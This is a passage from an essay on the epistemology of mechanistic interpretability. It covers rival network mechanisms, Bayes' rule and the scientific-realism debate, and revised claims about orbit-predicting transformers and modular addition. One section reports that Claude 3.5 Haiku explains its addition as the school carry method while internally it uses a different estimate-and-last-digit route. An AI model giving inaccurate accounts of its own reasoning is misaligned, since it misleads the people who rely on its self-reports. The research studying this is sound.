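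The two networks differ in more than notation, although someone could fairly call them the same mechanism. Both take one number and add the amount, if any, by which the other exceeds it, and exchanging *a* and *b* turns either formula into the other. But *a* and *b* arrive at particular places in a real network, so the middle units hold different values on the same input. An intervention can therefore distinguish the networks, since forcing the middle unit to zero on the input (3, 5) makes the start-from-*a* network output 3, while the start-from-*b* network still outputs 5.

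The right answer depends on the claim. "It starts with one number and tops it up" is true of both networks. "Its middle unit is active only when *b* is larger" is true of only one, so anyone who makes that claim has to rule out the other network as a rival. The carry claim and the location claim about the adder differed in the same way.

Renumbering the hidden units, by contrast, is harmless. Swapping the two middle units of the comparing network, along with their weights, changes only their positions in a list. Each unit still computes what it did before and sends it to the same place. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings, but they shouldn't count as different mechanisms. Rescaling is nearly as harmless. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(2*z*) = 2·ReLU(*z*). The unit's value doubles, much as the number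 for a length doubles when it is measured in half-metres instead of metres.

At the other end is a network that finds the midpoint of the two numbers and goes up from there by half the gap between them:

$$\max(a,b)=\frac{a+b}{2}+\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)}{2}$$

Even the loose description "it starts with one number and tops it up" doesn't fit this network. Silencing both middle units on the input (3, 5) gives 4, which neither of the other networks would output.

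These cases suggest that an investigator can tell whether two accounts are rivals by working out what internal values each predicts, then checking whether renaming or rescaling the parts turns one set of predictions into the other. If it does, the two are the same account in different notation. Otherwise they compete, and the investigator needs evidence from inside the network. Quite different architectures can be rivals in this sense. For example, a feed-forward network with a separate layer for every step can behave the same way as a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at each step.

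### Two networks that draw the same skull

The examples so far are small enough to invent on paper. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a much richer pair from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. Each picture is the output of a small network that receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns that pixel's colour. The finished picture therefore shows everything the network does on its task. Each unit's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds the final image.

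One visitor's series of pictures led to an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network that generates this image into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layered structure new random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull using stochastic gradient descent, the usual method. The trained network's image looks identical to the original.

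The two networks look very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, no symmetry appears until the output layer, and earlier layers hold a patchwork of patterns that look little like a skull. The researchers then varied single weights. In the bred network, some weights changed a single recognisable feature, such as the height of the mouth, and one made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways with no evident meaning. The researchers published examples chosen to show both networks at their best, and released the full set so readers could check.

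The trained network may be orderly in a way that pictures of single units conceal, with its symmetry spread across combinations of units. Kumar and colleagues tested this by looking at the main directions of variation in each layer, and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the bred one still varied meaningfully. This makes hidden order in the trained network less likely, though another way of describing the activations might still reveal it. The contrast between the networks also held for two other Picbreeder images, and when the trained network used only ReLU units.

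*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets the contrast in terms of evidence: two internal organisations can be equivalent to someone who only observes outputs but differ for someone who intervenes. The skull networks match on the pixels, which are all the inputs that matter for the picture, but need not match at coordinates beyond its border, so they lie between the two grades. They are also tiny, and people picked the bred images for their appeal, so the comparison does not show how often networks trained for practical tasks are disorganised inside.

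Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. They report that GPT-3, a 2020 model, correctly totalled a list of nine pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but answered ten for nine chickens, ducks and geese in all three. They conclude that it used different algorithms for different objects. But they too are inferring a mechanism from behaviour, and a single counting mechanism that some words disturb would make the same errors.

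### What a certificate of faithfulness covers

Grade one arises because nobody can test every input. Mathematical proof can sometimes cover the untested inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply it to what they call interpretable replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a language model using features that people can label. One kind is the sparse autoencoder, and another is the transcoder, which imitates the computation that turns a layer's input into its output.

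Despite its title, the paper does not prove that interpretation must fail. Its formal contribution is a guaranteed limit on how far a replacement can stray from the original. For a transcoder *T* that imitates a computation *M*, the guarantee has the form

$$\lVert M(h)-T(h)\rVert_\infty\le\delta\qquad\text{for every } h \text{ in the region } \mathcal{H}$$

The left side is the largest difference in any single output number. The region contains the activations produced by a sentence and by versions of it with synonyms swapped in, together with everything in between. A program called a verifier proves an upper bound, δ, on the difference, and a search for inputs that make the difference large gives a lower bound. The exclusive-or networks show why both are needed. On the square between 0 and 1, a search along the edges finds no difference between them, but they differ by 1 at the centre,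 so any valid δ must be at least 1.

Ladner and Althoff found that the difference grows in later layers of GPT-2, an older language model. Both the differences found by search and the proven limits grew, so a weak verifier does not explain the increase. Retraining a sparse autoencoder to improve the guarantee cut its proven limit by about 90%.

They also tested whether the same features stay active when one word is replaced with a synonym. They compared the 20 most active features before and after the swap, and measured the overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Averaged over layers, the overlap was 0.78 for an autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B and 0.37 for one on GPT-2. Some of this instability may come from the language model itself, because such swaps changed the model's prediction of the next word 21% of the time.

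A small δ rules out grade-one rivals within the region, which no finite set of tests can do, but it does not rule out grade-two rivals. Suppose part of a model computes a maximum in the start-from-*a* way and its replacement computes it in the start-from-*b* way. The difference is zero on every input, so the replacement gets a perfect certificate. But the replacement's middle unit is active only when the original's is inactive, so anyone who infers the original's mechanism from the replacement will describe the wrong one. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Ladner and Althoff, found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features, which suggests that this problem is more than a logical possibility.

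### Whether training narrows the field

A defender of the inference from behaviour can reply that training does not select among the rivals at random. If training favours simple solutions, most of the rivals that a critic can write down will never occur. If training always produced the smallest mechanism for a given behaviour, and a result like the theorem about smallest machines held for neural networks, complete knowledge of the behaviour would be enough to identify the mechanism.

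The reply works on the exclusive-or networks. One common measure of a network's simplicity is the sum of its squared weights, which many training procedures deliberately keep small. Including the constant, the sum is 10 for the counting network and 6 for the comparing network. Someone who knows that training favours small weights has reason to expect the comparing network, and to predict an output of 2 at (2, 0). This doesn't help someone choose between the start-from-*a* and start-from-*b* networks, because they are mirror images and any measure that treats the two inputs alike must score them equally.

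D'Amour and colleagues studied what happens when training does choose the simplest solution by such a measure. They analysed a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the outgoing weights *θ*. When there are more hidden units than training examples, many settings of *θ* fit the examples perfectly, and the researchers took the smallest:

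$$\text{minimise } \lVert\theta\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_i)=y_i \ \text{ for every training example } i$$

Two networks that start with different random incoming weights then have practically the same error on ordinary test data, but the functions they compute are almost as different as that error allows. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to do damage, tripled the error of one network and barely affected the other. Each network had the smallest *θ* that its random incoming weights allowed, so a preference for simplicity does not rule out rival mechanisms. Because the shift was chosen to do damage, the result does not show how often ordinary inputs would reveal these rivals.

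The skull networks are also evidence against this reply. An organised solution existed for the same network structure, but training produced one with far more distinct internal patterns. Perhaps the trained network is simple by some other measure, such as being easy to reach from random weights. But an investigator who chooses the simplest account means the one that is easiest to state. For example, "it draws one side and mirrors it" is a short description of how to draw a skull, but it is false of the trained network.

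Better evidence for the reply comes from language models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained models from different seeds and measured how much their next-word predictions differed during training. The predictions converged sharply, diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, while smaller ones never did. Predictions also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. This suggests that scale removes some of the variation that D'Amour and colleagues described. However, these results concern outputs, and the skull networks show that similar outputs can come from very different internals.

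Evidence about mechanisms is mixed. Hu and colleagues cited work in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent, but researchers have also attributed different algorithms to networks that all learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. An investigator who wants to rely on simplicity should therefore retrain the network from several seeds and examine the mechanism in each copy. If the same mechanism keeps appearing, that supports relying on simplicity for this task and training method. If the mechanisms differ, the investigator has found rivals that produce the same behaviour.

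## Weighing how much success should raise confidence

An investigator who has retrained an addition network twenty times and found a carry mechanism in most of the copies has good reason to expect one in the next copy, and more reason than someone who has never looked inside such a network. Suppose both hypothesize that a new network uses a carry, and the hypothesis correctly predicts every output they check. The first investigator should end up more confident, even though both have seen the same success. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, can be used to calculate how much more.

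### Bayes' rule for a successful account

Let *R* stand for "the account is right" and *S* for "the account succeeded", meaning that it passed some stated test, such as predicting 500 outputs. The probability that an account is right, given that it succeeded, is

$$P(R\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(S\mid R)\,P(R)+P(S\mid \text{not }R)\,P(\text{not }R)}$$

*P*(*R*) is the prior, the probability before any test that the account is right. *P*(*S* | *R*) is the probability that a right account passes, which can be below 1 because researchers sometimes derive its predictions incorrectly. *P*(*S* | not *R*) is the false-positive rate, the probability that a wrong account passes.

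Suppose right accounts pass 95% of the time and wrong ones 10%. With a prior of 0.5, a successful account is right with probability

$$\frac{0.95\times0.5}{0.95\times0.5+0.10\times0.5}\approx0.90$$

With a prior of 0.05, the same success gives only

$$\frac{0.95\times0.05}{0.95\times0.05+0.10\times0.95}\approx0.33$$

Counting the accounts makes the lower figure less surprising. If 100 of 2,000 proposed accounts are right, 95 of the right ones and 190 of the 1,900 wrong ones pass. That means 190 of the 285 successful accounts, or 67%, are wrong. This share is the error rate of the inference, and it is much higher than the false-positive rate of 10%.

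The rule is easier to use with odds. Dividing 0.95 by 0.10 gives a *likelihood ratio* of 9.5, and success multiplies the odds that the account is right by that number. Even odds become 9.5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 2. The table shows how the result depends on the prior and the false-positive rate, assuming that right accounts pass 95% of the time.

| Prior | Wrong accounts pass 10% | Wrong accounts pass 50% | Wrong accounts pass 95% |
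|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

In the last column the likelihood ratio is 1, and success changes nothing.

### Success shared with a rival

The likelihood ratio is also 1 when two accounts predict the same outputs. For example, an investigator might start with a probability of 0.3 that a network adds by carrying, 0.1 that it estimates the sum and then matches its last digit, and 0.6 that it works in some other way. Either of the two named methods would get all 10,000 sums right. Suppose a network that worked in some other way would have a 10% chance of doing so. If the network gets every sum right, the three probabilities become about 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13. The carry account is then more than twice as probable as it was, but still exactly three times as probable as the estimating account.

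This is how an investigator can be impressed by an account's success and still have no evidence for it over its closest rival. The example also shows that the false-positive rate is an average over all the ways an account could be wrong. For the carry account it is

$$\frac{0.1\times1+0.6\times0.1}{0.7}\approx0.23$$

Someone who had not thought of the estimating method might have put it at 0.10 and concluded that the carry account was 81% probable instead of 65%. Finding a rival explanation therefore lowers the confidence that past success justifies, even without a new test.

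More tests help us choose between two accounts of a network's mechanism only if the accounts predict different results. Each of the thousand exclusive-or inputs along the edges of the square leaves the odds between the comparing and counting networks unchanged, because both networks give the same output there. Testing the input at the centre decides between them, because their outputs differ there.

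### The base rate and the no-miracles argument

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, express the no-miracles argument in terms of probabilities, building on an objection that the philosopher Colin Howson published in 2000. In their reconstruction, the realist says that a current theory is very likely to be successful, very likely to succeed if it is true, and unlikely to succeed if it is false. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.05, the theory is 99.7% likely to be true given its success.

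By using the 0.9 figure, the realist has assumed nearly everything the argument was supposed to show. Given the other two figures, a theory can have a 90% chance of success only if it already has a 94% chance of being true.

Howson objects that the argument ignores the base rate, the proportion of true theories in the population from which this one comes. Magnus and Callender illustrate the mistake with a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If one person in a thousand has the disease, about 51 in a thousand will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Many people say that a patient who tests positive is 95% likely to be ill, which would be correct if about half of those tested had the disease. Magnus and Callender cite a study that found that this mistake is common among physicians.

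A realist could answer that the relevant population is the theories that mature sciences hold, nearly all of which succeed. Magnus and Callender reply that scientists chose those theories largely because they succeeded, so the false ones in the group succeed too. The same applies to published accounts of networks. If researchers publish an account only after it has predicted the network's outputs, every published account passes that test, so passing does not distinguish the right accounts from the wrong ones. Automated search makes this worse, because a program that tries a thousand wrong accounts, each with a 1% chance of passing, will find about ten that pass.

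Magnus and Callender then present realists with a dilemma. If there is some independent way to know that most current theories are true, the no-miracles argument is superfluous. If there isn't, realists have to assume a high base rate, which anti-realists deny. The first half seems too strong, because a base rate can be known without being high. If 30% of accounts in some field are right, nobody should believe an untested one, but success on the test above raises the probability to 80%. The second half is harder to answer for scientific theories. People with a disease eventually develop symptoms, which show whether the test was right, but Magnus and Callender point out that true theories have no comparable later sign. An account of a network can be checked later if the network's makers know how it works and disclose it.

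Defenders of the argument have mostly disputed the choice of population. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) confines the argument to well-established theories, and Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the base rate charge treats theories as though they were drawn at random. They have a point, since an investigator who has already studied twenty adders didn't choose the carry account at random. But this is only a reason to think the prior is higher than for a random guess. If good judgement makes a right account ten times as likely, a prior of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 1,000. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, reports that two critics of Henderson make the same objection, that a bias towards true theories does not by itself put any lower limit on the prior.

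Others would treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation instead of a probabilistic argument. Dyck, in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, sees little hope for a purely probabilistic version, but thinks this alternative would limit the argument. It also would not help much with networks. The best explanation anyone has offered for a network's correct sums may be that it carries digits, but someone deciding whether to rely on that explanation still needs to know how often such explanations are right.

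Classical statistics also offers a defensible way to do without priors. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, argues that Howson misunderstood it when he accused it of the base-rate fallacy. Classical statisticians report how often a test errs and do not claim to give the probability that a particular hypothesis is true. A researcher comparing two tests of accounts may need only their error rates, but an engineer who wants to rely on one successful account needs the probability that it is right, which cannot be calculated without the base rate.

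### The same gap in the pessimistic induction

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, applied the statistical criticism to the opposing argument, which uses the success of false theories to show that success is a poor sign of truth. Laudan claimed that for every highly successful past theory that we still think refers to real things, he could find half a dozen successful ones that we think do not. Even if we grant this ratio and treat theories that refer as true, it doesn't show how well success indicates truth, because it also depends on what share of all theories were true. If true theories succeed 95% of the time and false ones 10%, we should expect six false successes for every true one when one theory in 58 is true. We should expect the same ratio if success carries no information and one theory in seven is true.

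Laudan's list therefore cannot show which of these explanations is correct. It gives the share of successful theories that were false, but how reliable success is as a test depends on how often false theories succeed. To estimate that, Lewis proposed drawing a random sample of theories known to be false and counting how many had succeeded. A list of interpretability claims that fitted the evidence and were later revised has the same limitation, because it leaves out the wrong accounts that failed at once.

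Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, doubts that anyone could draw such a sample. He asks whether it would include only the proposals of eminent scientists or everything published in a journal. Adding bad proposals that nobody took seriously would make success look like a more reliable test, although nothing about the successful theories had changed. He also thinks Lewis mistakes the purpose of Laudan's argument. On his reading, Laudan wanted to break the realist's link between success and truth, and did not need to show that present theories are probably false.

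Saatsi's objection about the sample matters less for networks, because researchers can decide in advance who will propose accounts and record every one, including those that fail. Their results will apply only to accounts proposed in that way. His reading of Laudan makes the argument more modest and easier to defend. Cases like the optical aether show that false theories can pass demanding tests, so the false-positive rate is above zero, but they do not show how high it is.

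A count of past failures can also mislead if the failures are concentrated in one place. Saatsi describes a company whose board of ten has changed 240 times in ten years. A new director might expect most of the board to be gone soon, but all the changes could have involved a single seat. Twenty revised accounts could likewise all concern one much-studied behaviour. Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, argues that a pessimist has to show that our predecessors' unreliability is relevant to our own. If the revised accounts all rested on probes, their failure is little evidence about accounts that have survived interventions.

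### Estimating the prior from a record of success

The philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, whose 2018 argument Nyström defends, think that realists can get at the base rate indirectly. They agree with Howson that one theory's success is not enough. Their version of the no-miracles argument starts from how often theories in a whole field succeed. Since every success comes from either a right account or a wrong one,

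$$P(S)=P(S\mid R)\,P(R)+P(S\mid \text{not }R)\,\bigl(1-P(R)\bigr)$$

and so

$$P(R)=\frac{P(S)-P(S\mid \text{not }R)}{P(S\mid R)-P(S\mid \text{not }R)}$$

The prior probability that an account is right cannot be lower than the overall success rate minus the false-positive rate. Suppose researchers have tested 100 accounts of small networks and 50 passed. If right accounts pass 95% of the time and wrong ones 10%, then about 47% of the accounts were right, and one that passed is right with probability 0.89. Passing can make an account more likely right than wrong even when the success rate is low. If only 20 of the 100 had passed, about 12% would have been right, but one that passed would still be right with probability 0.56. Dawid and Hartmann's rule of thumb is that the success rate should be at least about twice the false-positive rate.

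This repairs the logic of the argument, and people who disagree about the success rate can test more accounts until they agree. But the calculation also uses the false-positive rate, which cannot be found from the record of successes. If wrong accounts pass 40% of the time, the same 50 successes imply that only 18% of the accounts were right, and that a successful one is right with probability 0.35. Nyström says that the realist still has to justify the assumption that false theories rarely succeed. That assumption would be a bad one for a task that many mechanisms can do perfectly.

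Florian Boge, a critic whom Nyström answers, asks why success should carry over from old theories to a new one. He imagines somewhat successful weather forecasters in ancient Greece and asks whether we should expect a new forecaster to do equally well just because she also talks about the weather. Nyström replies that if we know nothing else about her, her colleagues' record is the best guide we have, and that anyone who thinks she differs should say how. For networks, it is often easy to say how a new case differs. A record of explaining two-layer adders is a poor guide to accounts of a large language model, where the parts are harder to identify and fewer inputs can be checked.

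Boge also points out that incompatible theories cannot all be true. Nyström agrees, and says that if many of them succeed, it is sensible to conclude that false theories often succeed. Researchers can therefore calculate a minimum false-positive rate without knowing how a network works. Suppose ten teams propose accounts of the same network, each contradicting all the others, and eight correctly predict its outputs. At most one account is right. If it is among the eight, then seven of the nine wrong accounts passed, and the false-positive rate for that network and that test is about 78%. Otherwise, the rate is higher.

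### Accounts nobody has thought of

Scientists often support a theory by ruling out the alternatives, but they may not have thought of all of them. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, traces this worry to Duhem, who asked whether we could ever dare to say that no other hypothesis was imaginable. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argues from history that scientists have typically missed serious alternatives that their successors later accepted, and that today's scientists are probably doing so too. For example, physicists who compared theories of gravity in 1800 could not have ruled out general relativity, because none of them had thought of it. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes him as saying that our minds are "not well-suited to exhausting" the possibilities.

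In terms of probability, he claims that people give too little weight to the possibility that none of the accounts they considered is correct. Suppose an investigator considers two accounts of a network, A and B, and gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A test then gives a result that A predicted and B ruled out. If A and B were the only possibilities, A is now certain. But suppose the investigator had reserved a probability of 0.3 for accounts nobody had thought of, and divided the rest between A and B in the same proportions. If an unknown mechanism had an even chance of producing the test result, the probability of A after the test would be 0.74. With 0.6 reserved, it would be 0.44.

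The test doesn't show how much probability an investigator should reserve for explanations not on the list, but there are reasons to reserve a lot. People tend to think first of the methods they use themselves, and nothing in training favors those methods. Few people would have proposed the patchwork that Kumar and colleagues found in the trained skull network. However, researchers can generate more candidates by training more networks. They can also write down every explanation they think possible before seeing an answer key. The share of cases in which none matches the key is a direct estimate of how much probability they should have reserved.

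### Believing part of an account

In response to Laudan and Stanford, some realists accept that successful theories are often wrong as a whole, but try to identify the part of a theory that its success does support.

One way to make success stronger evidence is to count only novel predictions, which are predictions of facts that nobody used in building the theory. The classic example is the prediction of a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow. An account of a network that researchers have adjusted until it fits 500 outputs would fit them whether or not it was right, so the fit has a high false-positive rate. A surprising prediction about a different kind of input should have a lower one. If right accounts pass such a test 70% of the time and wrong ones only 2%, the likelihood ratio is 35, and a pass raises a prior of 0.05 to 0.65. Magnus and Callender acknowledge that stricter definitions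 of success produce larger shifts in confidence, but insist that the base rate still determines the final level. A successful novel prediction about a network would justify more confidence in the account relative to any rival that predicted something else, but not relative to a rival that predicts the same outputs on every possible input, however surprising those outputs are.

Structural realists believe what a successful theory says about relations and suspend judgement about the things related. Magnus and Callender mention that John Worrall proposed this position because it might accommodate both the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction. For example, Fresnel's aether does not exist, but his equations for how much light a surface reflects survive in the later theory of electromagnetism. Applied to mechanisms, this position would justify believing in the structure that rival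 mechanisms share. An observer of the lamp that lights on every sixth press can believe in a six-step cycle and leave open whether the ring inside has 12 states or 18.

Claiming only what several rival accounts share is often sensible, because the shared claim is at least as probable as the sum of their probabilities. In the three-way example, success left the carry account at 0.65 and the estimating account at 0.22. Both adders work out the last digit exactly, so the claim that the network does this has a probability of at least 0.87. But the shared structure may have too little detail to explain anything. The network that computes a maximum by starting from *a* and the one that starts from the midpoint have little in common except that they output the larger number. The same equation can also describe very different things, as the diffusion equation does in physics and in population genetics.

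Entity realism, which Ian Hacking and Nancy Cartwright proposed in 1983, supports belief in the entities a scientific theory describes without requiring belief in the theory itself. Hacking pointed to physicists who sprayed electrons or positrons onto a metal ball to change its charge while they were looking for something else. He argued that people who can use electrons as tools have good reason to believe in them, even if current theories of the electron are wrong. By the same argument, researchers would have good reason to believe in a network component or a pattern of activations if they could reliably use it to change the output in a planned way.

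Entity realism would not justify a claim about what the component does. An entity realist could fairly say that *MIB* found something real in its adding model, even though what looked like the carry was probably the tens digit. This helps more with patterns spread across many units, whose reality is disputed, than with single units, whose existence nobody doubts. Magnus and Callender doubt that either form of partial realism can separate structure from entities cleanly. The carry illustrates the difficulty, because a value is a carry partly because of its relation to the digits around it.

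### The quantities to measure

The no-miracles argument fails for a single account of a network unless we have a prior probability that the account is correct. Dawid and Hartmann's version is sound if we also know how often wrong accounts succeed. The pessimistic induction shows that success can mislead, but not how often, unless we have a count of the failures. Stanford's argument holds, though the size of the problem probably varies between tasks. The hardest objection to answer is underdetermination by a rival account that predicts identical behaviour, because no success rate can favour one account over the other. An investigator can choose between them by their prior plausibility or by examining the network's internals.

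Magnus and Callender suspect that sweeping debates about realism go nowhere because nobody can find the base rates. They expect progress on "retail" questions, about particular things such as atoms, where scientists can often estimate the relevant rates independently. Particle physicists did this when they looked for the W particle, using separately tested theories to work out how often other events would mimic it. Accounts of networks can be retail questions of this kind if researchers measure four quantities:

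- the base rate, which is the share of all proposed accounts that are right, counted before anyone discards the failures;
- the share of right accounts that pass the test;
- the share of wrong accounts that pass it, counted separately for those whose predictions differ from the truth on some input and those whose predictions never do;
- the share of networks for which the right account was not on anyone's list.

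Researchers can use Bayes' rule to calculate the inference's error rate from the base rate and the two pass rates. If they have an answer key, they can also measure it directly by counting the wrong inferences.

Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, treats people's methods of inference as instruments, like thermometers, whose reliability others can check. On that view, the four quantities describe a group of investigators using a certain method on certain networks. Just as a thermometer that is accurate in a kitchen may be useless in a furnace, an error rate measured on small adders could greatly understate the rate for a large language model.

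## Checking the record of claims that fitted and were later revised

Laudan built his case against scientific realism on a list of successful theories that scientists had abandoned. Interpretability is much younger than physics, but researchers have already corrected enough claims about networks to start a similar list. In two of the cases below, a network's success at a task suggested a method that closer study did not support. In the other two, researchers had checked their account against the network's internals, but later work narrowed or challenged it.

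### Orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets very accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, gravity, and could apply the same law to problems that had nothing to do with orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits has made the same step. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 would be perfect.)

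Since Newton's laws had generated every training example, it is tempting to conclude that the network had learned them. If it had, it should need only a few examples to learn to output the force on a planet, which depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that described its predictions. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. The program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received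 the true masses, positions and velocities.

The evidence is still behavioural, because it concerns what the network learns next, not what happens inside it. A network might compute something like a force and still fail to connect it to a new output after brief training. A program that must fit a short formula to poor predictions may also find a different one each time, so five formulas needn't mean the network contains five laws.

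Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks' top predictions were legal moves at least about 90% of the time, which suggests they kept track of the board. When the researchers trained a network further to output the board, it often got the board wrong, but in ways that left the same moves legal. They also measured whether a network treats two sequences of moves alike if both lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one that started from random weights scored 0.71.

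Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside similar networks and first found a practical reason for the original result. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. The best linear readout of position from those codes reached an R² of only about 0.86, and a network that represents positions imprecisely cannot accurately compute distances or forces.

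Liu and colleagues then trained networks on plain coordinates, with some noise added to make the networks robust, and varied how many past positions each network received. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Networks given more past positions also predicted better over many steps. So a network can predict orbits very well by a coherent method that resembles Kepler's more than Newton's.

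Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the original task, and their evidence comes from probes. The force is a particularly easy thing for a probe to find. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is roughly

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+(\Delta t)^2\,a_t$$

where *a* is the planet's acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A layer that holds two past positions and an accurate prediction of the next therefore gives away the force in a simple weighted sum, however the network arrived at the prediction. Changing the value that a probe reads as the force, or as the width of the ellipse, and checking that the predicted orbit changes to match would be stronger evidence for either account.

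### How Claude adds and how it explains its addition

The estimating adder has a real counterpart. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic language model, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum at about 92, another computes the last digit, 5, and the two results are combined to give 95. This method gives the correct sum whenever the estimate is off by less than five.

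When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. As an account of Claude's mechanism, that explanation correctly predicts every sum that Claude gets right. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. If so, nothing in training would have made Claude's explanation match its method.

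The researchers supported their account by intervening on a text in which Claude had to work out the year a journal published a volume, which involved adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When they replaced the internal signal for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as their account implied. But Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts. The part it missed could include a carry, although Claude's description of its own method is no reason to expect one. Claude does seem to do the ones-column step of the school method, working out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5.

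### The trigonometric account of modular addition

The next case starts from much stronger evidence. It concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. For a long time the network got only the training sums right, but it then learned to answer nearly all the others too. Their account of its method uses trigonometry and can be illustrated with the 12-hour clock.

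First, the network places each number on a circle. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, and the network stores the cosine and sine of each angle: (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6. It then combines them by two standard identities:

$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B=(-0.5)(-1)-(-0.87)(0)=0.5$$

$$\sin(A+B)=\sin A\cos B+\cos A\sin B=(-0.87)(-1)+(-0.5)(0)=0.87$$

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is the position of 2. Finally, the network scores each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the computed position. The score is 1 for 2, about 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, on the opposite side. The network outputs the answer with the highest score, which is 2.

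On a single 113-hour clock, the right answer would score 1 and its immediate neighbours 0.998, the cosine of one hour's angle. The network avoids this near-tie by using five circles at once. Moving from one number to the next takes 14/113 of a turn on one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2.

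Nanda and colleagues checked the account in several ways. Any function of two numbers on a clock can be written as a sum of waves, so finding waves in a network proves little. The evidence for the account is that this network needs only five frequencies. Scores built from those five alone explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units in one layer with values from simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the network's error measure by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The researchers reported broadly consistent results for other clock sizes and for networks with more layers.

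### Clock and Pizza

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a network can place numbers on circles and answer every sum correctly without using the trigonometric method, which they called the Clock. They compared two networks that added numbers on a 59-hour clock. One was a standard one-layer transformer like Nanda's. In the other, they fixed the attention to weight every position equally.

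The Clock has to multiply numbers from one input by numbers from the other. Attention can do this, but without it the network has only addition and simple units such as ReLU. The network with fixed attention used a method that suits these operations. It takes the midpoint of the two inputs' positions on the circle and works out the answer from that point's direction. On the 12-hour clock, all pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on one straight line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the areas around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

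The midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60° after a full turn, which is the position of 2. But the further apart the inputs are, the closer their midpoint is to the centre, and the weaker the signal. The formulas for the scores differ only by this factor:

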